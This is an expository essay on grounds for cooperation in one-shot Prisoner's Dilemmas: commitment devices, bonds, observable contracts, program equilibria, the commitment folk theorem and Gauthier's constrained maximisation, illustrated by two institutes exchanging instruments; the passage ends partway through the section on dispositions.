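# Commitment, mutual inspection and prediction as grounds for cooperation in one-shot dilemmas

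## The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and the case for defection

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both are worse off when both defect than when both cooperate. Historians usually credit the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who studied military strategy at the Rand Corporation and ran an early experiment with it in 1950. Albert Tucker supplied the story behind the name, in which a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each freedom for testifying against the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), much of the recent literature is a search for conditions under which the players would or should cooperate.

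A one-shot dilemma is a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, so neither player can reward or punish the other in a later round. Theorists have proposed three grounds for cooperating even then: a player can bind itself before it chooses, let the other player inspect how it decides, or predict that the other will cooperate. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) combine these ideas in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, which sketches how two institutions that have inspected each other's policies, culture and personnel might cooperate without a contract. Whether such approaches can work depends on what the case for defection assumes.

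### An exchange between two institutes

Suppose two research institutes, Alder and Birch, each own an instrument worth $1 million to its owner and $3 million to the other institute. The institutes are in different countries, and no court will enforce a deal between them. On the same morning, each must either ship its instrument or keep it, and neither will learn what the other did until a crate arrives or fails to arrive. They will never deal with each other again, and nobody else will hear of the exchange.

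If both ship, each gives up something worth 1 and receives something worth 3, so each gains 2. If both keep, nothing changes. If Alder ships and Birch keeps, Alder loses 1 and Birch, which now has both instruments, gains 3. Shipping is cooperation and keeping is defection. The table lists Alder's payoff first.

| | Birch cooperates (ships) | Birch defects (keeps) |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder cooperates (ships)** | 2, 2 | -1, 3 |
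| **Alder defects (keeps)** | 3, -1 | 0, 0 |

Any four payoffs create the dilemma if a player gets the most from defecting on a cooperator, less from mutual cooperation, still less from mutual defection, and the least from cooperating with a defector. An exchange of goods naturally produces this order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who each own a cap in the colour the other prefers, and concludes that any market for mutually beneficial exchange must overcome or avoid the dilemma. The numbers used here are convenient because the other side's cooperation always raises a player's payoff by 3, and the player's own cooperation always lowers it by 1.

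### Why each institute defects

If Birch ships, Alder gets 2 by shipping and 3 by keeping. If Birch keeps, Alder gets -1 by shipping and 0 by keeping. Keeping is better by 1 in either case, so Alder can choose without knowing what Birch will do. Game theorists say that one move *strictly dominates* another when it gives a higher payoff against every move the other player can make. Keeping strictly dominates shipping for Alder and, by the same reasoning, for Birch. Both therefore keep and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had shipped.

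Predicting what Birch will do does not help Alder decide. If *p* is Alder's estimate of the probability that Birch will ship, Alder's expected payoff is 2*p* - (1 - *p*), or 3*p* - 1, from shipping and 3*p* from keeping. Keeping is therefore better by 1 for every value of *p*. A director of Alder who is certain of Birch's good faith has as much reason to keep the instrument as one who is certain that Birch will cheat. Greater confidence in Birch raises Alder's expected payoff from defecting but gives it no more reason to cooperate. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who hopes to ground cooperation on prediction alone.

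Standard game theory assumes that the players are rational, that each knows the other is rational, and so on, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that the case for defection holds as long as each player knows its own payoffs. Defection would still give Alder a higher payoff than cooperation if Alder believed that Birch's managers were fools, or knew nothing about them.

The calculation uses the same *p* in both of Alder's expected payoffs, so it assumes that Birch is no more likely to ship if Alder ships than if Alder keeps. This seems reasonable for two institutes that decide separately and in secret, but less obviously so if they reach decisions in the same way. Some philosophers hold that a player facing an exact replica of itself should cooperate, because it can expect only mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Their opponents reply that the player's choice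 has no effect on the replica's, and that the player does better by defecting whatever the replica does. The dispute is unresolved, and it matters for cooperation by prediction.

A second way to describe the outcome uses the idea of a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of moves from which neither player can gain by changing its own move alone. As Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, write it, a pair of moves *a*\* is an equilibrium if, for each player *i* and every move *a*ᵢ open to that player,

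*u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ\*, *a*₋ᵢ\*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ\*),

where *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff and -*i* stands for the other player. With four cells one can check them all. From mutual cooperation, either institute can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by keeping its instrument. Where one ships and the other keeps, the one that ships can raise its payoff from -1 to 0. From mutual defection, an institute that switches to shipping drops from 0 to -1, so neither has a reason to move. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although mutual cooperation is better for both.

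Talking beforehand leaves this where it was. If the directors meet the night before and promise each other to ship, each still gains 1 the next morning by breaking the promise. Nor does it help to let one institute go first. David Hume described that case in 1740, with two farmers whose corn ripens on different days and who could each use the other's help. Put in terms of the institutes, suppose Alder ships on Monday and Birch decides on Tuesday, after the crate has arrived. Birch then chooses between 2 and 3 and keeps both instruments. Alder can see this coming, so it does not ship on Monday. (Here Alder does have to know something about Birch, namely its payoffs and that it will act on them.)

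### What repetition and reputation add

Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play their game a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues did not always defect. John Nash, who commented on a draft of their report, replied that this did not show defection to be irrational in a game played once. He was right to separate the two cases, because only repetition lets a player base its next move on what the other has just done.

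Suppose that Alder and Birch exchange instruments every year, and that after each exchange there is a probability *d* that there will be another. Suppose also that each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. An institute that keeps cooperating can expect a total of 2 + 2*d* + 2*d*² + ..., which equals 2/(1 - *d*). An institute that defects this year gets 3 now and 0 from then on. Cooperating does at least as well when 2/(1 - *d*) ≥ 3, so with these payoffs two purely selfish institutes can sustain cooperation if *d* is at least one third.

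If both sides know exactly which exchange will be the last, they will defect in it, since nothing follows. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the exchange before that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier exchange back to the first. Game theorists call this *backward induction*. Even when the last exchange is not known in advance, repetition permits cooperation but does not guarantee it. Permanent defection by both sides remains an equilibrium, and the folk theorem shows that there are equilibria with any proportion of mutual cooperation from none to all.

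Reputation works in a similar way, with third parties in place of the original partner. If others learn that Birch cheated Alder, and Birch loses later business worth 2, then keeping both instruments brings it only 1, whereas an honest exchange would have brought it 2. Birch now has a selfish reason to ship if it expects Alder to ship. But changing the 3 in the table to a 1 means that the table no longer describes a Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs of a one-shot dilemma already include every consequence that the players care about, so an argument that brings in future partners or future rounds has changed the game. Such an argument may still be a very good one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry acknowledges that many supposed examples, including the defence budgets of military rivals and the prices set by two competing firms, fit the repeated game better. But it gives no reason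 to cooperate when the parties will not meet again and no one is watching, or when so much depends on one encounter that no later loss could outweigh the gain from defecting.

### Cooperation in the laboratory

People often cooperate in one-shot dilemmas. *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schneider and Shields, 2022) describes an earlier experiment by Charness and colleagues in which strangers played anonymously. A lone defector earned 7 and a lone cooperator earned 1. About 23% of players cooperated when mutual cooperation paid each player 3, and 60% cooperated when it paid 6. The dominance argument predicts no cooperation in either case. Reputation cannot explain the difference, because play was anonymous in both.

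One explanation is that the players have *social preferences*, meaning that they care about what the other person earns as well as their own earnings. Schneider and Shields tested which preferences these were by making the rewards for cooperation unequal in some games. Players who stood to earn 4 from mutual cooperation cooperated significantly more often when their partner would also earn 4 than when their partner would earn 6. A wish to maximise the total would have made them more likely to cooperate when their partner would earn 6. The result suggests that players dislike inequality, at least when both choose at the same time.

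A dislike of unequal payoffs can change which choice a player prefers. In one of the models that Schneider and Shields use, a player who earns *x* while the other earns *y* values the outcome at (1 - *α*)*x* - *α*|*x* - *y*|, where *α* runs from 0 for someone wholly selfish to 1 for someone who cares only about equality. With the standard payoffs, any player with *α* above one fifth prefers mutual cooperation to defecting on a cooperator, but still prefers to defect on a defector. Two such players each want to match the other's choice, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium alongside mutual cooperation. *Explaining cooperation in the finitely repeated simultaneous and sequential prisoner’s dilemma game* (2016) notes that people who would cooperate with a like-minded partner may not dare to, because they cannot see the partner's preferences. The same paper cites another possible explanation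 for cooperation in one-shot experiments, which is that subjects mistake the game for a repeated one.

If the social-preference account is right, people who cooperate are not counterexamples to the case for defection. The experimenter's table lists only money, and many of these people were not in a Prisoner's Dilemma once their other concerns are counted. Alder and Birch are a harder case because each cares only about its own payoff, and the table includes everything at stake. Something other than goodwill would have to justify shipping the crate.

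### Commitment, inspection and prediction

Commitment changes what Alder will do. Inspection lets Birch see what Alder will do. Prediction is what Birch concludes from what it has seen.

Commitment, mutual inspection and prediction are easy to confuse because none of them achieves much alone. If Alder irrevocably orders its carrier to ship the instrument, Birch can keep its own and collect 3, so a useful commitment has to be conditional on what Birch is committed to. If Birch cannot observe the commitment, it has no reason to respond to it. If Birch can observe only Alder's present intentions, it learns little, since Alder would gain by abandoning them overnight. If Birch merely predicts that Alder will ship, the calculation above still applies, and keeping is better by 1 at every value of *p*.

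Together they challenge the assumption hidden in *p*. Suppose Alder can adopt a rule to ship only if it establishes that Birch will ship, and Birch can read that rule and has adopted a similar one. What Birch does now depends on which rule Alder has. If the two rules do lead to shipment, which is far from obvious, Alder gets 2 by keeping its rule and 0 by replacing it with a plan to defect, because Birch will detect the plan. Duclaux and colleagues point out that when players choose computer programs that read one another's code, rather than choosing moves, one player's choice can affect what the opponent does. The dominance argument remains valid for the choice between shipping and keeping, but the players now choose their rules first.

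Rules of this kind require each side to know something about what the other knows. Suppose Alder and Birch each secretly obtain the other's rule. Each institute then knows that the other is ready to cooperate with a cooperator. But Alder does not know that Birch has read its rule. As far as Alder can tell, Birch knows nothing about Alder's rule and will therefore keep its instrument, in which case Alder should keep its own. Birch is in the same position. The exchange fails, even though each has read the other's rule, because neither knows that the other has done so.

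Alder and Birch lack *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge between two parties if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a waiter who spills gravy on a guest's gown. He knows he is at fault, and he can see from her glare that she knows it too. When he says aloud that it was his fault, she learns nothing new about the accident, but she now knows that he knows, he knows that she knows this, and further levels follow if each can work out what the other infers. Alder and Birch could do the equivalent by having representatives of both institutes read and sign a record of both sets of rules in the same room. The record would create common knowledge only if each institute could follow what it implies and knew that the other could too, just as the waiter's apology works only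 because he can count on the guest to understand it.

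## Commitment: ways of binding a future choice

A party makes a commitment when, before choosing, it removes an option, makes one less attractive, or hands the choice to a fixed rule. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why this can help a party, even though it could always decline to use an extra option. Other parties act on what they expect it to do, so an option that would tempt it later can affect how they treat it now.

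His best-known illustration comes from *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became a chapter of the book. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows this, so the seller has no reason to believe him when he says he won't go above $16,000. Suppose the buyer now makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he loses $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who sees the bet can accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer has gained by attaching a penalty to a choice he could previously make without one.

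The bet works because the seller's best reply depends on what the buyer will do. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's best reply is the same whatever the other does, so Alder would only lose its instrument by issuing an irrevocable order to ship. Schelling includes a dilemma of this kind among his examples and notes that an unconditional promise by one player achieves nothing in it. The promise has to depend on what the other player does.

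Suppose again that Alder decides on Monday and Birch on Tuesday, but that Birch has committed beforehand to copying whatever Alder does. Alder then gets 2 if it ships and 0 if it keeps, so it ships. On Tuesday Birch would prefer to keep and get 3, but it has to ship and gets 2. Without the commitment it would have got 0. Only Birch has to bind itself, because its commitment gives Alder a selfish reason to ship.

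Half of Birch's rule needs no binding. If Alder keeps its instrument, Birch will want to keep its own, since 0 is better than -1. Schelling would call that half a warning, meaning a statement of what the speaker would have reason to do anyway. The hard part is Birch's promise to give up a $1 million instrument after Alder's has safely arrived. Schelling illustrates how hard such promises can be with a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly promise not to inform on him. Both want the promise to bind, but they may find no way to make it do so. In desperation, the prisoner could confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose him if he talks.

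### Posting a bond

The prisoner's secret is a bond, something of value that a party loses if it breaks its word. Money is a more convenient bond. Suppose Alder and Birch each deposit *b* million dollars with an escrow agent. The agent returns an institute's deposit if the institute ships and confiscates it if the institute keeps. Alder's payoffs are now as follows.

| | Birch ships | Birch keeps |
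|---|---|---|
| **Alder ships** | 2 | -1 |
| **Alder keeps** | 3 - *b* | -*b* |

Alder does better by shipping if 2 > 3 - *b* when Birch ships, and if -1 > -*b* when Birch keeps. Both conditions reduce to *b* > 1, so a deposit of more than $1 million makes cooperation dominant, as defection was before. A smaller deposit is worse than none, because Alder would still keep its instrument and would also lose the deposit, which is $500,000 if *b* is one half. Schelling argues more generally that a penalty too small to change the choice is just a loss, which a sensible party avoids.

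Posting a deposit helps Alder only if Birch posts one too. If only Alder posts one, Alder ships its instrument and Birch keeps its own, so Alder gets -1 and Birch gets 3. If neither posts one, both get 0, and if both do, both get 2. These are the payoffs of the original dilemma, so institutes that had to post deposits separately and irrevocably would face the same problem again. The escrow agent can solve this by returning any deposit that arrives alone, so that Alder risks nothing by sending its money first.

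Someone still has to enforce the bond. According to Schelling, an enforceable promise requires an authority that can punish and some way to tell when punishment is due. The escrow agent can easily see that a crate has arrived, but it is harder to tell whether the instrument inside works as well as it did last week, so the agent may miss a disguised defection. If the agent detects defection with probability *q*, the expected penalty is *qb*, so the deposit must exceed 1/*q*. With a 50% chance of detection, that is more than $2 million. Some promises leave nothing to observe, and the parties then have to tie their bargain to something else. Schelling gives the example of someone who bribes a voter in a secret ballot and has to make payment depend on who wins the election.

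The authority is a harder problem for Alder and Birch, since no court will enforce a deal between them. The escrow agent could run off with both deposits. If the agent keeps whatever it confiscates, it has a reason to accuse an honest institute. If the money goes to the injured party instead, Birch could keep both instruments and offer the agent a share of the deposit to ignore the breach. Schelling imagined institutions that would specialise in holding other people's commitments and whose success would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. Such an escrow firm would lose more in future business than it could gain from one bribe. Alder and Birch would still meet only once, but the firm would expect to serve other clients later.

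Such a firm will charge a fee. Each institute gains $2 million when both ship and nothing when both keep, so each could pay up to that amount and be no worse off than without the exchange. Almost any fee would exceed the gain from an exchange worth only a few dollars.

Schelling also suggested dividing the exchange into small steps, which requires no enforcer. Two people who have each agreed to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does can pay in instalments, so that neither risks more than one instalment on the other's good faith. This turns a single encounter into a repeated one, with the usual problem that both sides may know which instalment is the last. It also helps little when the object being exchanged, such as a scientific instrument, does not work in pieces.

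### Hiring an agent

A party can also bind itself by letting someone else choose. Schelling observed that an agent with inflexible instructions can hold a position that the person or firm that hired it would abandon, if the other side can see the instructions. An agent may also have its own reasons to stand firm. For example, an insurance company can threaten to sue over a car accident more convincingly than its customer can, because it needs to protect its reputation in later claims.

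Suppose each institute appoints an outside agent to decide whether its instrument goes, and each agent reads both contracts before deciding. Each contract pays the agent $2,000 if both instruments go, $1,000 if neither goes, and nothing otherwise. Each agent wants to do whatever the other does, and both earn most if both instruments go. If Birch replaces its agent with one who has orders to keep the instrument, Alder's agent will read those orders and keep Alder's instrument too. Birch would then get 0 instead of the 2 it would have got by leaving the contract alone.

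*Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) proved that, when the agents' contracts are common knowledge, every Pareto optimal outcome can become the unique subgame perfect equilibrium of the game that the principals play through their agents. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that contains no empty threats, because every player would want to carry out its plan at every stage. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010), which shares an author with the earlier paper, describes the result more narrowly, as covering outcomes that improve on some Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Mutual shipment qualifies on either description, since it gives both institutes 2 and the only equilibrium of the original game gives them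 0.

The result depends on the contracts being visible. If Birch's agent cannot see Alder's contract, the contract cannot affect what that agent does. Alder then gains 1 by telling its own agent to keep the instrument, and Birch gains 1 by doing the same. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) argued more generally that secret contracts cannot serve as commitments that change Nash equilibrium outcomes if principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort and everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of managing an agent.

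Katz added that these conditions typically fail. A firm may design a manager's pay purely to motivate the manager or to share risk, and the same terms may then commit the manager to certain behavior towards other firms. This exception barely helps Alder and Birch. Suppose it is well known that museums and laboratories pay their curators by the number of loans they arrange. Birch could then predict that Alder's curator will ship, and would keep both instruments. Alder would be protected only if its curator's decision depended on Birch's arrangements, which the curator cannot see.

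Even a visible contract gives little assurance if the parties to it can secretly replace it. Suppose Alder shows Birch its agent's contract in the afternoon, then offers the agent $10,000 that night to keep the instrument. The agent gives up a $2,000 fee, Alder expects to gain $1 million, and Birch sees nothing unusual until no crate arrives. This is an undetectable deviation, a change in what a party will do that leaves everything the other side observes unchanged. Birch's managers can foresee it, so the contract gives them little more assurance than a spoken promise would.

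Increasing the agent's penalty does not help if the money would go to Alder, because Alder can waive it. Schelling noticed the same weakness in the house buyer's bet, where the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. Most contractual penalties only move money between people, so if everyone concerned can join the negotiation, they can cancel the penalty and share what they save. Schelling thought that a bet with many people would bind more firmly, because bringing them all together would cost so much.

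### Conditional commitments made at the same time

Alder and Birch decide on the same morning, so neither can see the other's choice first and copy it. Each could instead announce, "We will ship if you ship." But Kalai and colleagues point out that a pair of commitments like this does not determine what happens, because both promises are kept whether both institutes ship or neither does. And if Alder had promised to match Birch while Birch had promised to do the opposite of Alder, no outcome would satisfy both promises. Kalai and colleagues give the more familiar example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and offer to undercut any competitor by $50, where no two prices make both advertisements true.

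The promises are circular because each refers to an action that depends on the other promise. In 1971, Nigel Howard tried to avoid this circularity with a hierarchy that has plain moves at the bottom and, at each level above, rules for responding to the level below. The system became complicated, and few people applied it.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program equilibrium*, found a simpler solution, in which players submit computer programs to play on their behalf. Because a program is also a file that other programs can read, each player can submit one that reads the opponent's program, cooperates if the two texts are identical, and defects otherwise.

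This program compares the other program's text with its own, without having to predict what the other program will do. The comparison always finishes and has only one answer. If Alder and Birch both submit the program, the texts match and both instruments go. If Birch submits anything else, even a program that always cooperates, the texts differ and Alder's program defects. Birch then gets at most 0, so it has no reason to submit a different program.

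The two copies form a *program equilibrium*, which is a pair of programs, each able to read the other, such that neither author gains by submitting a different one. Duclaux and colleagues write the definition in the same form as that of a Nash equilibrium. Let *U*ᵢ(*π*ᵢ, *π*₋ᵢ) be player *i*'s payoff when *i* submits program *π*ᵢ and the other player submits *π*₋ᵢ. A pair of programs *π*\* is a program equilibrium if, for each player *i* and every program *π*ᵢ that *i* could submit,

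*U*ᵢ(*π*ᵢ\*, *π*₋ᵢ\*) ≥ *U*ᵢ(*π*ᵢ, *π*₋ᵢ\*).

The definition applies only if any two permitted programs will finish running and produce a move. Two programs that ignore their input and always defect are also a program equilibrium, because neither author can improve on a payoff of 0 by submitting a different program.

Tennenholtz's solution is sensitive to trivial differences between the programs. If Birch's programmer adds a blank line, both programs defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call the equilibria that Tennenholtz constructed "very brittle". The directors of Alder and Birch could avoid this problem by agreeing on an exact text the night before. Nobody would have to enforce the agreement, because once Alder expects Birch to submit the agreed text, Alder gets 2 by submitting it too and at most 0 by submitting anything else.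 Talking beforehand is useful here because the programs can read each other. In the original game, neither side had any reason to keep a promise to ship.

It also matters that the file each side reads is the file that runs. A shared computer can guarantee this for software. Duclaux and colleagues say that devices such as company bylaws and government constitutions could serve as programs, but people have to carry out bylaws, so two organisations with identical bylaws may behave quite differently.

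### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues extended the idea from programs to commitment devices of any kind. They define a device as anything that selects a move for its owner in response to the other player's device. If *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the sets of devices available to the two players, a function *R* assigns one pair of moves to each pair of devices. Since each device responds to the other device rather than to the move it selects, every pair has a definite outcome.

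They illustrate this with a divorce in which each spouse can cooperate or be aggressive, and the payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse may hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. With the standard payoffs, the spouse who chooses the row gets the following:

| | Other hires flexible lawyer | Other hires tough lawyer | Other has no lawyer, cooperates | Other has no lawyer, is aggressive |
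|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Tough lawyer** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **No lawyer, cooperates** | -1 | -1 | 2 | -1 |
| **No lawyer, is aggressive** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Whatever the other spouse chooses, hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any alternative, and it is better when the other spouse hires one too. It is therefore an equilibrium for both spouses to hire flexible lawyers, who then cooperate. Kalai and colleagues include the options without a lawyer because they want commitment to be *voluntary*. Each player must be free to play the original game without committing, and the other player's device must not be able to detect which move an uncommitted player has in mind. This is why a flexible lawyer is aggressive even towards an unrepresented spouse who was going to cooperate.

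Their main result is that every finite two-player game has a single voluntary set of devices whose equilibria produce every payoff pair that is both feasible and individually rational. A payoff pair is feasible if some lottery over the cells of the table would give it on average. It is individually rational if each player gets at least what it could secure when the other tries to minimize its payoff. Alder and Birch can each always secure 0 by keeping their own instrument, so in the standard table the theorem covers every feasible pair in which neither gets less than 0.

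Mutual cooperation is one such pair, but so is mutual defection, and some of the others are very unequal. In one lottery, there is a one-third chance that both institutes ship and a two-thirds chance that Alder keeps while Birch ships. Alder gets 2⅔ on average and Birch gets 0, and the right devices can support this as an equilibrium too. The folk theorem for repeated games yields the same set of payoffs. Neither result determines which equilibrium the players will reach.

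Under the devices given in the proof, each player submits a description of a lottery over the cells, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move. If the two lotteries differ, both fallback moves take effect. If they match, the fractional part of the sum of the two numbers determines the cell. Suppose Alder and Birch both submit the unequal lottery above, with 0.7 from Alder and 0.6 from Birch. The sum is 1.3, so the fractional part is 0.3. This falls in the first third of the range from 0 to 1, so both ship. If the fractional part had been above one third, Alder would have kept and Birch would have shipped.

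In equilibrium each player picks its number uniformly at random. The fraction is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever number the other player submits, so neither can tilt the lottery in its favour. Alder also cannot gain by naming a different lottery, because that triggers Birch's fallback, which holds Alder to the lowest payoff Birch can impose, and the agreed lottery gives Alder at least that much. A player who does not want to commit submits a special symbol instead of a lottery, and both fallbacks take effect.

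Alder and Birch do not need the lottery for ordinary cooperation. Each can name the outcome in which both ship, with keeping as the fallback, which amounts to Tennenholtz's program in another form. The lottery matters in games where only one side can win at a time. Kalai and colleagues describe a game in which a player gains 10 if the other gives way, and two players who fight get 2 each on average. If both players are to receive the same average payoff, programs like Tennenholtz's, which randomise independently, can give them at most 3⅛ each. A joint lottery to decide who gives way raises this to 5 each on average.

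All this requires devices that observe one another perfectly and that their owners cannot override. The discussion of inspection covers noisy observation. Kalai and colleagues say that they are mapping mathematical possibilities and that their devices may not be natural in real life. They also leave open where the devices come from. The shops in their example could make workable conditional offers in a newspaper, but the newspaper or some legal body would have to reject any advertisement that failed to set a definite price.

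The theorem also assumes that the players know each other's payoffs. Birch, however, might be the only one who knows that its instrument is faulty and is not worth $3 million to anybody. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* criticises earlier work for neglecting such private information, and proposes devices that reveal it only under certain conditions. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the folk theorem to players with private information, but adds the requirement that the payoffs give no player an incentive to misrepresent what it knows.

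### Joint commitment backed by reputation

Krellner and Han (2025), in *Words are not Wind*, use a mathematical model to study how promises without guaranteed compensation could sustain cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They focus on *joint* commitments, which bind only if both parties make them. Marriage vows are an example, since one person's "yes" has no effect if the other says "no". The escrow agent gives Alder and Birch the same protection by returning the deposit if only one of them pays.

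The model has a population of 100 players. In each round, two players picked at random play a game in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's, by 3 under the standard payoffs. Each player has a good or bad opinion of every other. Before the game, each of the two decides whether to offer a commitment. If both offer, their arrangement becomes public and each gives up some payoff, which might represent an expensive wedding. Everyone then watches the two play, although each observer sometimes mistakes cooperation for defection or the reverse. Observers form a good opinion of a player who cooperates within an arrangement and a bad opinion of one who defects, but they don't judge players who have no arrangement.

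Krellner and Han compare nine strategies. Players who follow the one they propose offer a commitment only to partners they consider good, and cooperate only inside an arrangement. Under the standard payoffs, two such players who trust each other get 2 each, less the cost of the arrangement. A "faker", who makes the commitment and then defects, gets 3, less the cost. But afterwards only observers who misperceived the defection think well of the faker. In a very large population where observers make mistakes 5% of the time, about 5% will think well of a faker and about 95% will think well of a player who keeps commitments. Fakers therefore find few partners who will trust them. In the simulations, the proposed strategy became very widespread and cooperation was common.

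Judging players only on what they do within arrangements avoids a problem in earlier models of reputation. If observers condemn every defection, a player who refuses to help a known cheat loses standing too. Under more forgiving rules, observers excuse the refusal only if they also think badly of the cheat, and observers often disagree about a player's reputation. In this model, the player can decline the arrangement without being judged for it. This works only if everyone knows for certain which players have made an arrangement, as Krellner and Han assume.

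Reputation enforces this kind of commitment. Even if two players never meet again, the people who watch them will remember what they did, so a defector's payoff depends on how those people treat it later as well as on its immediate gain of 3. But nobody else will hear of the exchange between Alder and Birch, so a solemn joint commitment would give them no more reason to ship than their directors' promises did the night before.

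## Dispositions: whether an agent can bind itself without an enforcer

Alder and Birch have no escrow agent, visible contract or watchful neighbours to bind them from outside. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that an agent can instead be bound by its own disposition, a settled tendency to choose in a certain way. If Birch can see that Alder is disposed to ship to partners of a certain kind, Birch may respond to that disposition as it would to a bond.

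Gauthier wanted to show that self-interested people have reason to be moral. In *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983), he proposed that rational people would base their choices on moral principles in cooperative dealings, provided they expected others to do the same. His agents know exactly who they are and what they want, and they need not care about anyone else. He accepted that pursuing one's own aims is perfectly rational when one's surroundings are fixed, as they are for a shopper facing posted prices. But when other people adjust their choices to one's own, egoists may fall further short of their own goals than some non-egoists do, as happens when two institutes both keep their instruments.

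### The argument premise by premise

Gauthier compares two kinds of agent. A *straightforward maximiser* always takes the action with the highest expected payoff, so it keeps its instrument. A *constrained maximiser* honours a mutually beneficial arrangement even when breaking it has a higher expected payoff, provided it expects enough cooperation in return. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Mintoff's *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (1993) reduces Gauthier's definition to the rule that a constrained maximiser cooperates if and only if its expected payoff from cooperating exceeds the payoff from mutual defection.

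Let *x* be Alder's estimate of the probability that Birch will ship. As before, Alder expects 3*x* - 1 from shipping and 3*x* from keeping. A straightforward maximiser compares these two numbers and keeps. A constrained maximiser compares 3*x* - 1 with 0, which is what each institute gets if both keep, and ships if *x* is above one third, even though it knows that keeping would bring it 1 more. If *x* is below one third, it keeps, so Birch cannot exploit it when it correctly predicts that Birch will keep.

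The argument has four premises:

1. A constrained maximiser cooperates with agents it recognises as constrained maximisers and defects on everyone else.
2. Agents can partly see one another's dispositions.
3. Because of this, a constrained maximiser receives more cooperation than a straightforward maximiser does, and under the right conditions it earns more overall.
4. If a disposition is rational to have, acting on it is rational too.

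Koons (1994) points out in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* that all of these also assume people can change how they make decisions.

Gauthier begins with agents who can plainly see each other's dispositions. Suppose a share *r* of the population are constrained maximisers. Each gets 2 when it meets another constrained maximiser and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2*r*. A straightforward maximiser always gets 0, because constrained maximisers recognise it and defect. Constrained maximisation therefore does better as long as there is anyone to cooperate with. Mintoff points out that this shows only that constrained maximisation beats straightforward maximisation, and that some third disposition might beat both.

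### How visible the disposition has to be

Real people are harder to read. Gauthier called them *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not infallibly. (Game theorists have since built models of translucent players, which belong with the discussion of prediction.)

Let *p* now stand for the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* for the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward maximiser for one of its own kind and loses its instrument. In all other encounters both sides defect and get 0. A constrained maximiser meets its own kind with probability *r* and then expects 2*p*. It meets a straightforward maximiser with probability 1 - *r* and then expects to lose *q*. On average it gets

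2*rp* - (1 - *r*)*q*.

A straightforward maximiser gains 3 whenever it fools a constrained maximiser and nothing otherwise, so it gets 3*rq* on average. Constrained maximisation pays better if 2*rp* > 3*rq* + (1 - *r*)*q*. Dividing both sides by 2*rq* gives

*p*/*q* > 1.5 + (1 - *r*)/(2*r*).

The 1.5 is the ratio of the 3 that a cheat gains to the 2 that honest partners get. The other term reflects what constrained maximisers lose to cheats, and it grows quickly as constrained maximisers become rare.

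| Share of constrained maximisers (*r*) | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| Nearly 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 51 |

Suppose constrained maximisers recognise each other 80% of the time and are exploited in 30% of their encounters with straightforward maximisers. If they are half the population, they average 0.65 and straightforward maximisers average 0.45. If they are a tenth of the population, they lose 0.11 on average while straightforward maximisers gain 0.09. The two do equally well when constrained maximisers are 30% of the population. If agents tend to adopt whichever disposition pays better, a population that starts with more than 30% constrained maximisers will end up with only constrained maximisers, and one that starts with fewer will end up with none. Gauthier's argument could explain why honest people stay honest among others like themselves, but it also implies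 that the first few honest people would do better by being dishonest.

In the calculation, *r* is fixed regardless of which disposition Alder chooses. Mintoff thinks this is inconsistent, because Gauthier criticises egoists for treating other people's choices as fixed, yet his own agents treat other people's dispositions as fixed when they choose a disposition. Gauthier could answer that nobody literally chooses a disposition, and that he uses the idea of choosing one only to ask which is best to have. Mintoff replies that the best disposition to have also depends on which dispositions others have, and those may depend on one's own.

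### Constrained maximisers who wait for each other

The first premise faces a difficulty even when both institutes are transparent. Suppose each can see that the other is a constrained maximiser. Alder will ship if it expects Birch to ship, and Birch will ship if it expects Alder to. Mintoff observes that neither fact gives either institute a reason to expect the other to ship. Both can therefore keep their instruments and still act in character. If both promise "We will ship if you ship", the promises fail for the same reason.

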